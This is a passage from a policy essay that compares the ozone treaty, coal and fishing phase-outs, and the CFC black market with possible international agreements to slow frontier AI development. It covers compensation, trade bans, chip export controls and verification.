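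Quebec's asbestos towns got help only after the mines had closed, when the provincial government set up a $50 million programme to attract other employers. The programme brought in poultry processing and brewing, and unemployment fell after the initial shock, so the late help was of some use. But while the mines were open, the coalition that defended them would not or could not back measures to make the towns less dependent on mining.

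Paying early can be very expensive if it only postpones closure. Godinho's *Ensuring a Just Transition* cites a German parliament estimate that the final run-down of hard coal mining between 2006 and 2018 cost €38 billion. The Netherlands, which had a smaller industry and plenty of natural gas, closed its mines in about ten years with union agreement, substantial support for workers and no severe lasting damage. Godinho concludes that investing in education, infrastructure and new businesses does more for a region in the long run than simple compensation.

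### Paying other countries' extra costs

The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed to set up in 1990, uses contributions from richer countries to pay developing countries to comply. It covers the incremental cost, meaning the extra cost of switching to the permitted alternative, net of any savings. For example, if a refrigerator factory must spend $4 million on new equipment and $1 million more on refrigerant during the changeover, but saves $500,000 on electricity, its incremental cost is $4.5 million. The Fund would not pay for the profits the factory might have made if the old gas had stayed legal.

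This rule keeps the bill fairly small, ties the money to a specific change, and gives officials something to check against invoices. The Fund also pays for training technicians and strengthening reporting. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), an article about the latest funding talks, reports that the Fund has approved at least 91 national plans for the first stage of cutting HFCs.

According to the same article, the treaty's technical panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029. On 7 November 2026 the parties, meeting in Kigali, agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $335 million of this is left over from earlier years. The remaining $360 million, in new contributions, covers 21 to 29 per cent of the need.

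EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the Secretariat called the package adequate, while many delegates thought it fell short of what countries will need. The unspent $335 million suggests that the Fund has been slow to spend its money on projects, so a larger sum might not have led to faster cuts. But the limits in the Kigali Amendment tighten on fixed dates whether or not the money arrives. A poor country that signed in 2016 on the understanding that others would pay its extra costs now has less reason to count on that.

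### How payment backfires

Paying people to stop doing something harmful can make it profitable to start. The best-known case involves HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. By the figure then in use, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can destroy it cheaply. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme linked to the Kyoto climate treaty, factories in developing countries earned one saleable credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, they kept out of the air.

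Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 and, as waste, 3 tonnes of HFC-23. At 11,700 credits per tonne, destroying the waste earns 35,100 credits, worth €351,000 at €10 each. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He also estimated that paying directly for the destruction would have cost about €100 million, compared with roughly €4.7 billion for the credits.

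The scheme's administrators foresaw the danger and allowed credits only for older plants, up to a level based on past output. Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM*, nevertheless found that two plants produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits and more once they could again. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian plants in a similar scheme raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels after a rule change let them earn more credits. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013, though scientists still detect more of the gas in the air than countries report emitting.

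The mistake was to base payments on the value of the avoided harm, which was enormous, instead of the cost of avoiding it, which was small. The Multilateral Fund's incremental-cost rule avoids this. An AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake, for example by paying developers for each dangerous training run they cancelled. Companies would then plan runs they never intended to carry out, so that they could be paid for cancelling them. Paying for the extra monitoring or security that a rule requires would be much safer.

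Expected payments can also encourage people to build too much beforehand. Many governments have bought fishing boats to shrink a fleet. *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) uses a mathematical model to show that owners who expect a buyback will invest in more boats than they otherwise would, which can leave the fish stock worse off. This result is theoretical, but the reasoning applies directly to chips.

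Expecting a buyback can lead a company to buy chips it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a company is considering buying $1 billion of chips and thinks there is a 50% chance of a limit. It would make $300 million without a limit and lose $600 million with one, an average loss of $150 million, so it should not buy. If it expects the government to buy back the chips at full price, it would lose nothing under a limit, its average gain would be $150 million, and it should buy. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from owners who would rather sell than register them. Such a program therefore needs to cover only chips bought before a date that has already passed. The tobacco law similarly based payments on 2002 quotas.

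German coal may show a milder version of the problem. An idle plant cost its owner about €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt each year, while the first auction allowed bids of up to €165,000 per megawatt. An owner could therefore lose money for three years or more and still come out ahead by winning at the highest price. Scott and colleagues think a few owners may have kept unprofitable plants open for this reason, but doubt that many did, because owners couldn't be sure of winning. Ember's *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants* (2020) found that the seven largest winners had together lost more than €200 million in the two years before the auction. This suggests that some would have closed soon anyway, though it doesn't prove that they stayed open for the payment.

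The ranking rule also had an unintended effect. It counted emissions per megawatt of capacity, which favoured closing modern plants because they ran for more hours. The first round closed plants that had opened in 2014 and 2015, while older, dirtier ones stayed open and then ran more often.

### Sunk costs, expected profits or nothing

A company that loses a business can claim for its sunk costs, meaning money it has already spent and cannot recover, or for the profits it expected to make, and the two amounts can differ greatly. RWE would have fully written off fourteen of its sixteen lignite units in its accounts by their closing dates. The other two, which opened in 2012, would still have had a book value of about €570 million in 2030. The €2.6 billion payment was more than four times that amount, though the €570 million leaves out land, mines and the extra cost of restoring the landscape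 early.

The German government therefore justified the payment mainly as compensation for lost profits. It first assumed that the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years. The European Commission doubted this, and also doubted that the forecasts properly accounted for rising carbon prices. In December 2022, Germany recalculated the lost profits for nine units, counting only profits up to 2026, and arrived at a present value of €2.2 billion. The €2.6 billion payment had a present value of only €1.7 billion because RWE would receive it in instalments until 2029.

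The payment now looked modest, mainly because electricity prices had risen. Germany's average wholesale price went from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies and invaded Ukraine. The payment had not changed since 2020, even when RWE agreed to close three units eight years earlier than planned. If the government had calculated lost profits from 2020 prices, the payment would have been much harder to defend.

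The later arrangement with LEAG handles this uncertainty better. The German news agency dpa reported that about €1.2 billion covers fixed costs, such as support for employees and restoring the mines, and that up to €550 million depends on lost profits. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, officials will calculate those profits by formula when each plant closes. LEAG will not receive the profit-based part if the plants are unprofitable by then.

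AI companies would find lost profits even harder to prove. Germany could use prices from a large market where companies trade electricity up to three years ahead. No such market exists for the future profits of a model that has not been built, so any forecast would come from the company making the claim.

Some critics think that hazardous industries should receive nothing, because polluters should pay for the damage they do and compensation is another subsidy for the companies that caused it. Nacke and colleagues worry that governments and companies that expect compensation later may build more coal plants now. But compensation can cost little compared with the harm it prevents. Srivastav and Zaehringer cite an unusually high estimate that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $1,056 of damage, but even a tenth of that is well above the average cost of coal compensation, $37.50 a tonne.

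The law may also limit a government's choice. RWE argued that the German constitution protects its plants, mines and operating licences, and Germany had already paid more than €2.4 billion in settlements after it sped up its nuclear exit. American courts are less generous about lost profits. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers without paying people who already owned some. It called the loss of future profits "a slender reed" on which to base a claim.

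A rule can also compensate an industry without public spending, as the ozone treaty did by making CFCs scarce. Governments would have to watch for the same effect in AI, where a limit that kept out new competitors could be very valuable to existing companies.

Compensating frontier AI companies for expected profits seems a mistake. Nobody can measure those profits, companies would have reason to exaggerate them, and investors who bought shares after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared had clear warning of possible limits. The case for compensating some sunk costs is better, since companies bought their chips legally and most of today's AI models are useful. A government could reduce those claims by giving notice of limits in advance. The table uses a hypothetical company that owns research chips with a book value of $40 billion, writes off $10 billion of that each year, and can recover 70 per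 cent of the remaining value by using the chips to serve customers.

| Notice before the limit takes effect | Value left in the chips | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 billion | $12 billion |
| Two years | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| Four years | Nothing | Nothing |

During a notice period, research continues and companies may rush to finish their most dangerous work. New chips that a company buys during this period should not count towards its compensation claim.

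### What a tenth of one per cent would buy

The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year. The largest share of output that any country has spent from its own budget on compensation for coal would come to about $32 billion a year in the United States. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned early in 2026 to invest well over $600 billion that year, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI. The compensation would equal less than three weeks of that investment.

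A budget of $32 billion a year would not come close to replacing expected growth. If a limit halved the $2 trillion valuation envisaged in Anthropic's leaked prospectus, making up that one company's loss would take the whole budget for 31 years. The money would go further on physical equipment. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $32 billion would buy about a million H100 chips, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Paying 20,000 displaced employees $300,000 each would cost $6 billion.

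The 0.1 per cent figure is only a pattern among countries closing coal plants slowly, and governments spend more in emergencies. In 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion, nearly 5 per cent of GDP, to rescue the financial system. But the government lent or invested most of what it spent and got much of it back, which it could not do with compensation for lost profits. Foreign donors are helping Indonesia and Vietnam pay to move away from coal, but they would not pay to compensate AI companies, because the countries with the largest AI industries are also among the richest.

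A levy on AI sales could raise more, as the levy on cigarette makers did for tobacco. A 2 per cent levy would raise $2 billion a year for every $100 billion of annual sales. It would be fairer than using general taxes, since the companies that kept selling would pay for those who lost. But it would also take money from the companies whose consent the government was trying to win.

### Who would have a claim

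**Shareholders** would lose the most money, but their claim to compensation is fairly weak. They made a risky investment in the hope of a very high return, and most AI proposals would leave their companies free to sell existing products. A government might still pay them something to get an agreement, as Germany did with RWE. It should treat that payment as part of the bargain, separate from any compensation for hardship.

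Lenders accepted a smaller return for a safer investment, and many lent against data centres that would lose value if demand for training fell. They too could have priced in the risk. But if many loans failed at once, the losses could damage pension funds and banks that had nothing to do with AI. Temporary loans to refinance sound data centres would address this better than grants, since the government could expect repayment.

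Towns with data centres would lose little while the sites kept running models for customers. A limit on building new data centres would hurt places that had spent money on roads and water supplies for sites that never opened. Electricity customers may have a stronger claim to compensation than the towns. If a utility built power stations for data centres that then used less power than planned, households could pay for the stations through higher bills, although they never stood to profit. A government could require developers to pay a deposit before a utility builds anything for them, which would cost taxpayers nothing.

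Most research staff at the frontier companies are well paid and could find other work, particularly if the agreement increased spending on safety research. Construction workers, cleaners and contractors have less to fall back on. Outside the international agreements, the coal plans gave workers only about 6 per cent of the money, and an AI scheme that began by negotiating with companies could easily do the same. Setting aside the workers' share before those negotiations would prevent that.

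Countries that buy AI from abroad would lose access to better models without having had any say in building them. They could claim compensation under the incremental-cost rule. If a health ministry had to pay $5 million for an approved medical system instead of $3 million for a general model, and the approved system saved $500,000 in staff time, the fund would pay $1.5 million. The fund would not cover the growth that a more powerful model might have brought, which could be the larger loss. Such a country might also reasonably ask for several years of money in advance, because rich governments agreed at Kigali to less than three-fifths of the lowest estimate of what was needed.

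## Bringing in rival countries and outsiders

Payments can persuade a country to join an agreement that would hurt it, but they work less well on a country that expects to gain by staying out. When other countries give up a harmful chemical, an outsider benefits without making cuts of its own, which economists call free riding. The outsider can also sell the chemical to the members' former customers, and factories may move there to escape the limits. This shift of harmful production, called leakage, undoes part of the members' cuts and gives them a reason to leave.

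Climate pledges have held up badly against free riding. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recalls that Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet that target and none did. World emissions had risen 32 per cent by 2004.

Barrett thinks an effective treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that negotiators who fix one of these usually give way on another. This happened repeatedly with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Russia joined with a limit far above its emissions. Canada was still 30 per cent over its target in 2005. The penalty for missing a target was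 a bigger cut in the next period, which a country could escape by bargaining for a looser limit or by missing that target too.

### How a trade ban can make joining pay

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that the ozone treaty overcame free riding by restricting trade with non-members. Under the original rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, each member had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A later ban would cover products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members also had to discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making the chemicals.

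OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. Before 1993, a country that made 1,000 tonnes of a controlled chemical and shipped 300 of them to a non-member counted 700 tonnes against its limit. After the change it counted all 1,000, which gave its exporters a reason to press their customers' governments to join.

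An imaginary world of ten identical countries shows how the ban works. A country that keeps using the chemical gains 5 points. Each country that gives it up provides 2 points of benefit to every country, including itself. These are the values that Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, used in an experiment. Suppose also that trade with each partner is worth 1 point and that a ban stops all trade between members and outsiders. If *k* other countries have joined, the payoffs are:

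joining = 2(*k* + 1) + trade
staying out = 5 + 2*k* + trade

Trade is worth 9 points to everyone without a ban, but under a ban it is worth *k* points to a member and 9 − *k* to an outsider.

| Others already in | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| 6 | 23 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 25 | 28 | 23 | 21 |
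| 9 | 29 | 32 | 29 | 23 |

Without the ban, a country always does 3 points better by staying out, even though each of the ten would get 29 points if everyone joined and only 14 if nobody did. With the ban, the advantage of staying out disappears once six others have joined, and after that every remaining country does better by joining.

The ban is useless or even harmful until membership reaches that point, since a country that joined alone would cut itself off from nine trading partners. The treaty's drafters addressed this with a minimum participation rule. According to UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from members that together accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption. A government could therefore ratify early at little risk, because neither the cuts nor the trade ban would bind it until enough others had ratified. In the imaginary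 world, a threshold of eight members would have the same effect.

Outsiders also have to lose enough from the ban. If trade with each partner were worth 0.3 points instead of 1, a country facing nine members would lose 2.7 points of trade by staying out but gain 3 by free riding. It would then stay out no matter how many countries joined.

Outsiders can retaliate, which greatly affects whether countries join. The table assumes that both sides lose trade under a ban. If members could cut off an outsider without losing anything, the tipping point would fall from six countries to three. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a promise not to retaliate against tariffs is not credible, and they find that retaliation makes it more likely that nobody joins.

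Some evidence suggests that the ozone treaty worked this way. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used countries' ratification dates to estimate how their decisions affected one another. As Barrett and Dannenberg describe this research, early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restrictions. Barrett adds that members never had to impose the restrictions. Outsiders believed the threat because members had their own interest in carrying it out to prevent leakage.

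The threat was also unusually easy to enforce. Customs officers can stop a drum of CFC, but they would have found it much harder to identify a circuit board that had been cleaned with CFC and no longer contained any. The treaty's drafters considered banning such products too, but the parties dropped the idea after experts judged it impractical. A climate treaty would need this kind of ban to stop leakage, but the ban would be hard to enforce because steel looks the same whether or not its maker burned coal.

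In some groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, any single player could force everyone into a game that linked trade to the public good. In other groups, the link took effect only if a majority voted for it. Groups that needed a majority attempted the link less often, but they coordinated better, succeeded more often and earned more overall. The game leaves out most of what governments worry about, but the result is a reason to agree on a penalty with other countries before using it.

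### The terms that brought in developing countries

Developing countries took little part in the early ozone negotiations. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of CFCs. Their own use was small but growing. Sunstein suggests that some developing countries had less to gain because skin cancer, the harm that most alarmed Americans, mainly threatens people with light skin.

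Under the 1987 terms in UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs". Its use could rise in the meantime, but not above 0.3 kilograms per person. Richer members promised to help these countries get safer technology and to arrange aid, but did not name a sum.

The allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person was generous. China and India had about 1.9 billion people in 1987, so together they could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of world CFC production at the time. Rich countries could not have protected the ozone layer for long if those two had stayed outside the treaty, and the Chinese and Indian governments presumably knew it.

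Because of the delay, companies might have built new CFC factories in developing countries to serve the growing demand. To prevent this, the treaty let richer countries produce up to 15 per cent above their own limits to supply developing members. A developing country could then get CFCs without building a factory whose owners and workers would later defend it.

These terms did not satisfy the largest developing countries. China and India joined after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs through the Multilateral Fund. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes the trade limits as the stick and credits the money with attracting China. India also feared depending on foreign companies for the new technology. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, studied Thailand, India and South Korea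 and concluded that trade measures and aid reinforce each other, though their combined effect varies by country. Without the money, the trade limits probably would not have brought in the countries whose growth mattered most.

### Why the United States would have cut alone

The United States, which led the negotiations, was less tempted to free ride. The EPA estimated that the treaty's benefits to the country would far exceed its costs. The figures, which Sunstein reproduces, are in billions of 1985 dollars.

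| | No controls | United States acts alone | Everyone follows the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 0 | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits of American cuts would have been about 65 times their cost even if no other country acted. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls. The United States still wanted a treaty because acting alone would only have delayed the damage by a few decades. By 2100, other countries' emissions would have done nearly all the same damage, as the rows on ozone show.

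The estimates depend heavily on assumptions. The EPA may have had an interest in justifying regulation, and it gave considerable weight to people born far in the future. A Canadian study of the whole world from 1987 to 2060 estimated a net benefit of roughly $900 billion, much less than the EPA found for the United States alone over a longer period. But nobody in the Reagan administration produced a serious calculation that pointed the other way, and the president's own Council of Economic Advisers agreed with the EPA. Sunstein argues that the belief that benefits exceeded costs mattered more than the precise number. In contrast, American officials believed the Kyoto treaty would cost the United States more than it gained, and the country stayed out.

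The estimates also limit what Barrett's argument can explain, because the United States did not need a trade ban to make cutting worthwhile. The ban and the aid mattered for countries where the benefit of cutting was less clear, including several in Europe whose governments wanted only a freeze in 1987.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. The closest are figures that the AI Futures Project chose to explain a rule, in which American regulation alone nearly halves the chance of an AI takeover. A government that accepted those figures would slow AI development whatever China did, just as the Reagan administration could justify cutting CFCs alone, but few officials accept anything like them. The downside of slowing AI is also harder to agree on. The EPA could estimate that replacing CFCs would cost $21 billion, whereas some officials think no benefit could justify losing the lead in AI.

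### What helps and what hurts in the case of AI

DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* describes the treaty as "remarkably particular" as well as remarkable. An effort to slow frontier AI would have some of the same advantages. Only a handful of companies can build frontier models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Ozone-depleting chemicals had similarly few makers, 15 by one count.

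The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Three companies, two of them South Korean, supply nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. A coalition of a few governments could therefore deny frontier computing power to almost any country except China, which makes its own, less advanced chips. Ozone negotiators had no leverage this strong, because many countries could have built a CFC plant.

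Both governments also have reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by Chinese scholars published at Tsinghua University, reports that the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao, who has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries' experts, reports similar worries on both sides about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Sun proposes that the governments treat each other as "co-risk bearers". In 2024 the two countries' leaders had already agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, but that agreement did not require either side to give up anything it wanted to do. Sun doubts that the two militaries can be open with each other soon, because trust is low and verification is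 difficult.

Several features of AI make it much harder than ozone:

- **Military rivalry.** An outsider that kept making CFCs gained some money. An outsider that kept building stronger AI might gain a military advantage, and the more its rivals held back, the larger that advantage would be.
- **Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a finished model's numerical settings, so that anyone can download and run it. Members of an agreement could block an outsider's paid service, but they could hardly recall a file that thousands of people had already copied.
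- **Copying of leading models.** A follower can train its model on a leader's answers or steal the leader's methods. This weakens a threat to cut an outsider off from the members' technology, because the outsider may already have it.
- **Defectors' gains may be permanent.** A country that cheated on refrigerants could sell them only until someone noticed. If a lead in AI speeds up AI research, a short period of cheating could produce a lead that the others never close.

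Rivalry can make the ban in the earlier table fail. Suppose an outsider gains 1 more point for every country that holds back, because it moves ahead of that country. With all nine others in, staying out is now worth 32 points and joining is still worth 29. If trade with each partner were worth 1.4 points instead of 1, joining would again be the better choice, but only for the last country to decide. The trade penalty would have to grow by more than a third to bring in that one country, and every other country would have to join against its immediate interest.

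Copying can also help restraint spread. When American companies gave up a market for CFC sprays, European companies filled it. If American AI companies slowed down, however, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy, so they would automatically slow down somewhat too. Leakage could still happen if customers and researchers moved to Chinese companies. The effect of copying would also do little to reassure a country that expects its rival to overtake it by its own efforts.

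Barrett's tipping point depends on many countries taking part, but in frontier AI two countries matter far more than the rest. If an AI agreement copied the two-thirds threshold and measured it in computing power, it might take effect without China, because the United States and its allies probably hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI chips. The agreement should therefore require ratification by both the United States and China.

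With only two main parties, the United States and China could each deter the other from resuming development by threatening to do the same. Barrett and Dannenberg note that trade deals are easier to keep than agreements on shared problems because each country can answer a breach directly. Barrett gives the example of the American steel tariffs of 2002. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the American tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat to resume development deters cheating only if each country can see a breach within its response window, the time it has to react effectively.

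The trade ban would be most useful for bringing in countries other than the United States and China. Companies could escape the limits by moving to Britain, France, Japan, India or the Gulf states. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed, any of these governments would lose more by being cut off from both countries' chips, models and customers than it could expect to gain by hosting those companies.

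### Chip controls and the ozone treaty's trade ban

The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the restrictions to rented computing power, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before the rule, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any.

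The rule reaches further along the production chain than the ozone ban did, because it restricts a service made with the chips. This is like banning circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. It may still be more practical, because data centre operators know and bill their customers, although a customer can conceal its identity by buying through another company.

| | Ozone treaty's trade ban | US chip controls |
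|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bring outsiders in and prevent leakage | Keep China behind |
| How a target escapes it | Join, or comply without joining | No stated way |
| Who decided on it | The parties, by negotiation | The United States, with pressure on allies |
| Technology | Members get help with substitutes | China loses access |
| What the target does | Joins | Builds its own chips, rents or smuggles |

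The most important difference is that countries could escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by obeying its limits. Under Article 4, members could trade even with a country that had never joined, if a meeting of the parties found that it was obeying the limits and had reported its data. China cannot end the chip controls by limiting its AI development, so the controls give it no reason to do so. They do give it a reason to develop its own chip industry, and each advance there weakens the threat of withholding chips.

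Still, the controls seem to hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November 2026 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. The estimate came from unnamed sources, and a company asking for relief has reason to exaggerate. If the estimate is roughly right, the controls have some bargaining value.

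To make chip export controls work like the ozone treaty's trade ban, the United States would have to offer China access to chips in return for limits and inspections. This would be riskier than selling refrigerant to a new treaty member. Refrigerant gets used up, but chips last for years, so China would still have them if the agreement collapsed. The United States could reduce that risk by renting China computing power in monitored data centres outside the country, which it could switch off. China would probably dislike depending on a service that its rival controlled, as India disliked depending on foreign refrigerant makers, so the offer might have to include some chips.

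Barrett warns that penalties become less credible as they become harsher, and that an agreement most countries consider unfair may provoke a trade war instead of compliance. China has shown that it can retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025 during a trade dispute with the United States. The American government also loses revenue when Nvidia cannot sell. Chip controls are closer to the version of the imaginary world in which both sides lose their trade than to the one in which the penalty costs the members nothing.

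### What China has delivered at home

A deal would depend on the Chinese government restraining its own companies, and the government has recently shrunk several industries by order. In February 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the coal industry to close 500 million tonnes of annual capacity within three to five years and the steel industry to close 100 to 150 million tonnes within five. Officials expected about 1.8 million people to lose their jobs, and the central government set aside 100 billion yuan to help them. By official count, both industries had beaten their targets by the end of 2018, having closed more than 800 million tonnes of coal capacity and more than 150 million tonnes of steel capacity.

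Output then rose. China made about 800 million tonnes of steel in 2015 and more than a billion in 2020. Coal production fell to about 3.4 billion tonnes in 2016 but reached roughly 4.8 billion by 2024. Part of the increase in steel is statistical, because in 2017 the government closed many unregistered mills and their customers moved to mills whose output is counted. But the government had also let companies replace old furnaces with new ones, and some claimed credit for furnaces that had long been idle. The authorities suspended these swaps in January 2020.

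Cutting capacity was a poor way to lower output, but it suited Beijing, whose main aim was to raise prices and stop companies from losing money. The cuts achieved that. Beijing also quickly relaxed limits that caused problems. In 2016 it told coal mines to work 276 days a year instead of 330. Coal prices rose by more than half, power stations ran short of coal, and by the autumn the government was letting mines work longer again.

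The Yangtze fishing ban is a stricter case. In January 2021 China began a ten-year ban on fishing in the river's main stream, its major tributaries and two large connected lakes. The government retired about 111,000 boats and moved some 231,000 people out of fishing, with payments, pensions and help finding work. Official surveys counted 1,249 Yangtze finless porpoises in 2022, up from 1,012 in 2017. Police still catch poachers, but the ban has lasted almost six years, probably because it forbids all fishing and boats with nets are easy to see from the bank.

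These cases are good evidence that Beijing can enforce a limit on Chinese companies when it wants to, especially a simple one, but weaker evidence that it would keep a promise to a rival. China had not agreed its coal, steel or fishing targets with any foreign government, no foreign government could inspect the results, and none of the three industries offered a military lead. A Chinese order limiting Alibaba or Moonshot would probably work. It is less certain that the state would apply the same limit to its own laboratories and keep it in place after a Chinese breakthrough or an economic slump.

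### Starting at home or starting with China

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for the United States and China to reach an agreement before either regulates seriously at home. The group's later paper on pacing suggests that in practice it may be better to start with American rules and then extend them to other countries.

The main argument for starting at home is speed. The government needs no partner, and the group believes it could impose a crude limit almost immediately, though some versions might need an act of Congress. Auditors would also gain experience before a foreign government depended on their results. China might adopt similar rules for its own reasons. If it did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

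The lead provides about a year at most, whereas the group thinks an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. An agreement would also give officials time to develop demanding rules, such as a ceiling on assessed risk. But it would need much stronger checks because a national government can hide things that a company cannot. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it was complying.

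History gives little reason to hope that others will follow a good example. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but when it began asking European governments to do the same in 1983, they still refused. Sunstein notes that by 1982 members of the American delegation were saying they would not have supported the ban if they had known what they had since learned. The treaty came nine years after the ban, following the discovery of the ozone hole.

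Conditional offers have not worked much better. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted one, and dropped it when they declined. Before the Kyoto conference it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if others did too, and settled for 8 per cent. Barrett takes these cases as signs that offering to do more if others join seldom changes what the others do. In each case, though, Europe's offer was small compared with what it asked of the rest of the world. An American offer to slow the most advanced AI companies would be worth far more to China.

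Domestic limits helped the ozone negotiations in one way, by giving DuPont a reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules. AI companies that already faced domestic limits would have a similar reason to lobby for a deal with China, but they could also lobby to repeal the limits, which would be easier to achieve.

Starting with China risks delay. Talks on an ozone agreement began in 1981, and countries signed the treaty six years later. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, AI could automate software engineering within one to four years. A government that waited for a finished agreement might have no safeguards in place when it most needed them.

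The United States could limit its own companies while negotiating with China, if the domestic limit is modest and has an expiry date. It could require companies to reserve 5 per cent of their computing power for published safety research and to admit auditors, which would hardly affect the American lead. It could also offer China a stricter common limit, with access to chips as part of the deal, and impose that limit only if China accepted. A sharp American slowdown without China makes sense mainly if the danger looks immediate, because it would use up most of the lead that makes the offer attractive.

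## Checking that the cuts are real

A government will hold back its AI companies only while it can tell whether its rival is doing the same. Compliance with the ozone treaty was easier to check, yet a large violation went unnoticed in its paperwork for years, until scientists found it by measuring the air.

### Reports, licences and a forgiving committee

Every party to the ozone treaty reports once a year how much of each listed chemical it made, imported, exported and destroyed. The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi works out each country's consumption from these reports and compares it with the country's limit. The Secretariat has no inspectors and cannot enter a factory, so the accuracy of its figures depends on what governments report.

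A later amendment, adopted in 1997, requires each party to license its imports and exports of the chemicals, which lets officials compare countries' records. If one country has licensed the export of 50 tonnes to another, and the other has licensed the import of only 20, the 30-tonne difference needs an explanation.

A committee of ten parties handles breaches. Another party, the Secretariat or the country itself can raise a case. The committee asks for an explanation and works out a plan with dates for getting back under the limit. The parties as a whole then choose from a list of responses that runs from help, such as money, training and technology, to warnings, and finally to suspension of treaty rights, including the right to trade in the chemicals.

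Russia was the treaty's hardest test. In 1995 it and several other former communist countries admitted they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFCs. The parties restricted Russia's exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Russia probably admitted the problem partly because it expected help. However, the parties could tolerate the delay because a few more years of Russian CFCs did limited damage.

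### The black market in CFCs

American factories stopped making CFCs for most uses at the end of 1995, when tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. Developing countries could legally make the gas until 2010, and Russian factories were still running, so it was cheap abroad. The US tax on it was $5.35 a pound in 1995, so a smuggler avoided about $160 in tax on a standard 30-pound cylinder.

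Smugglers used the treaty's exceptions. Importing recycled CFCs was legal, and customs officers could not easily tell them from new ones, so smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled. Others declared that a shipment was passing through Miami on its way to Latin America, then sold it in Florida. Customs officials there ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among illegal imports. Estimates of the amount smuggled into the United States in the mid-1990s ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, or about 3 to 7 per cent of what the country had used in 1986.

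Smuggling on that scale kept old air conditioners running but came nowhere near undoing the phase-out. The parties adopted the licensing rules largely in response to the smuggling, which declined as the old cars wore out and other countries closed their factories.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

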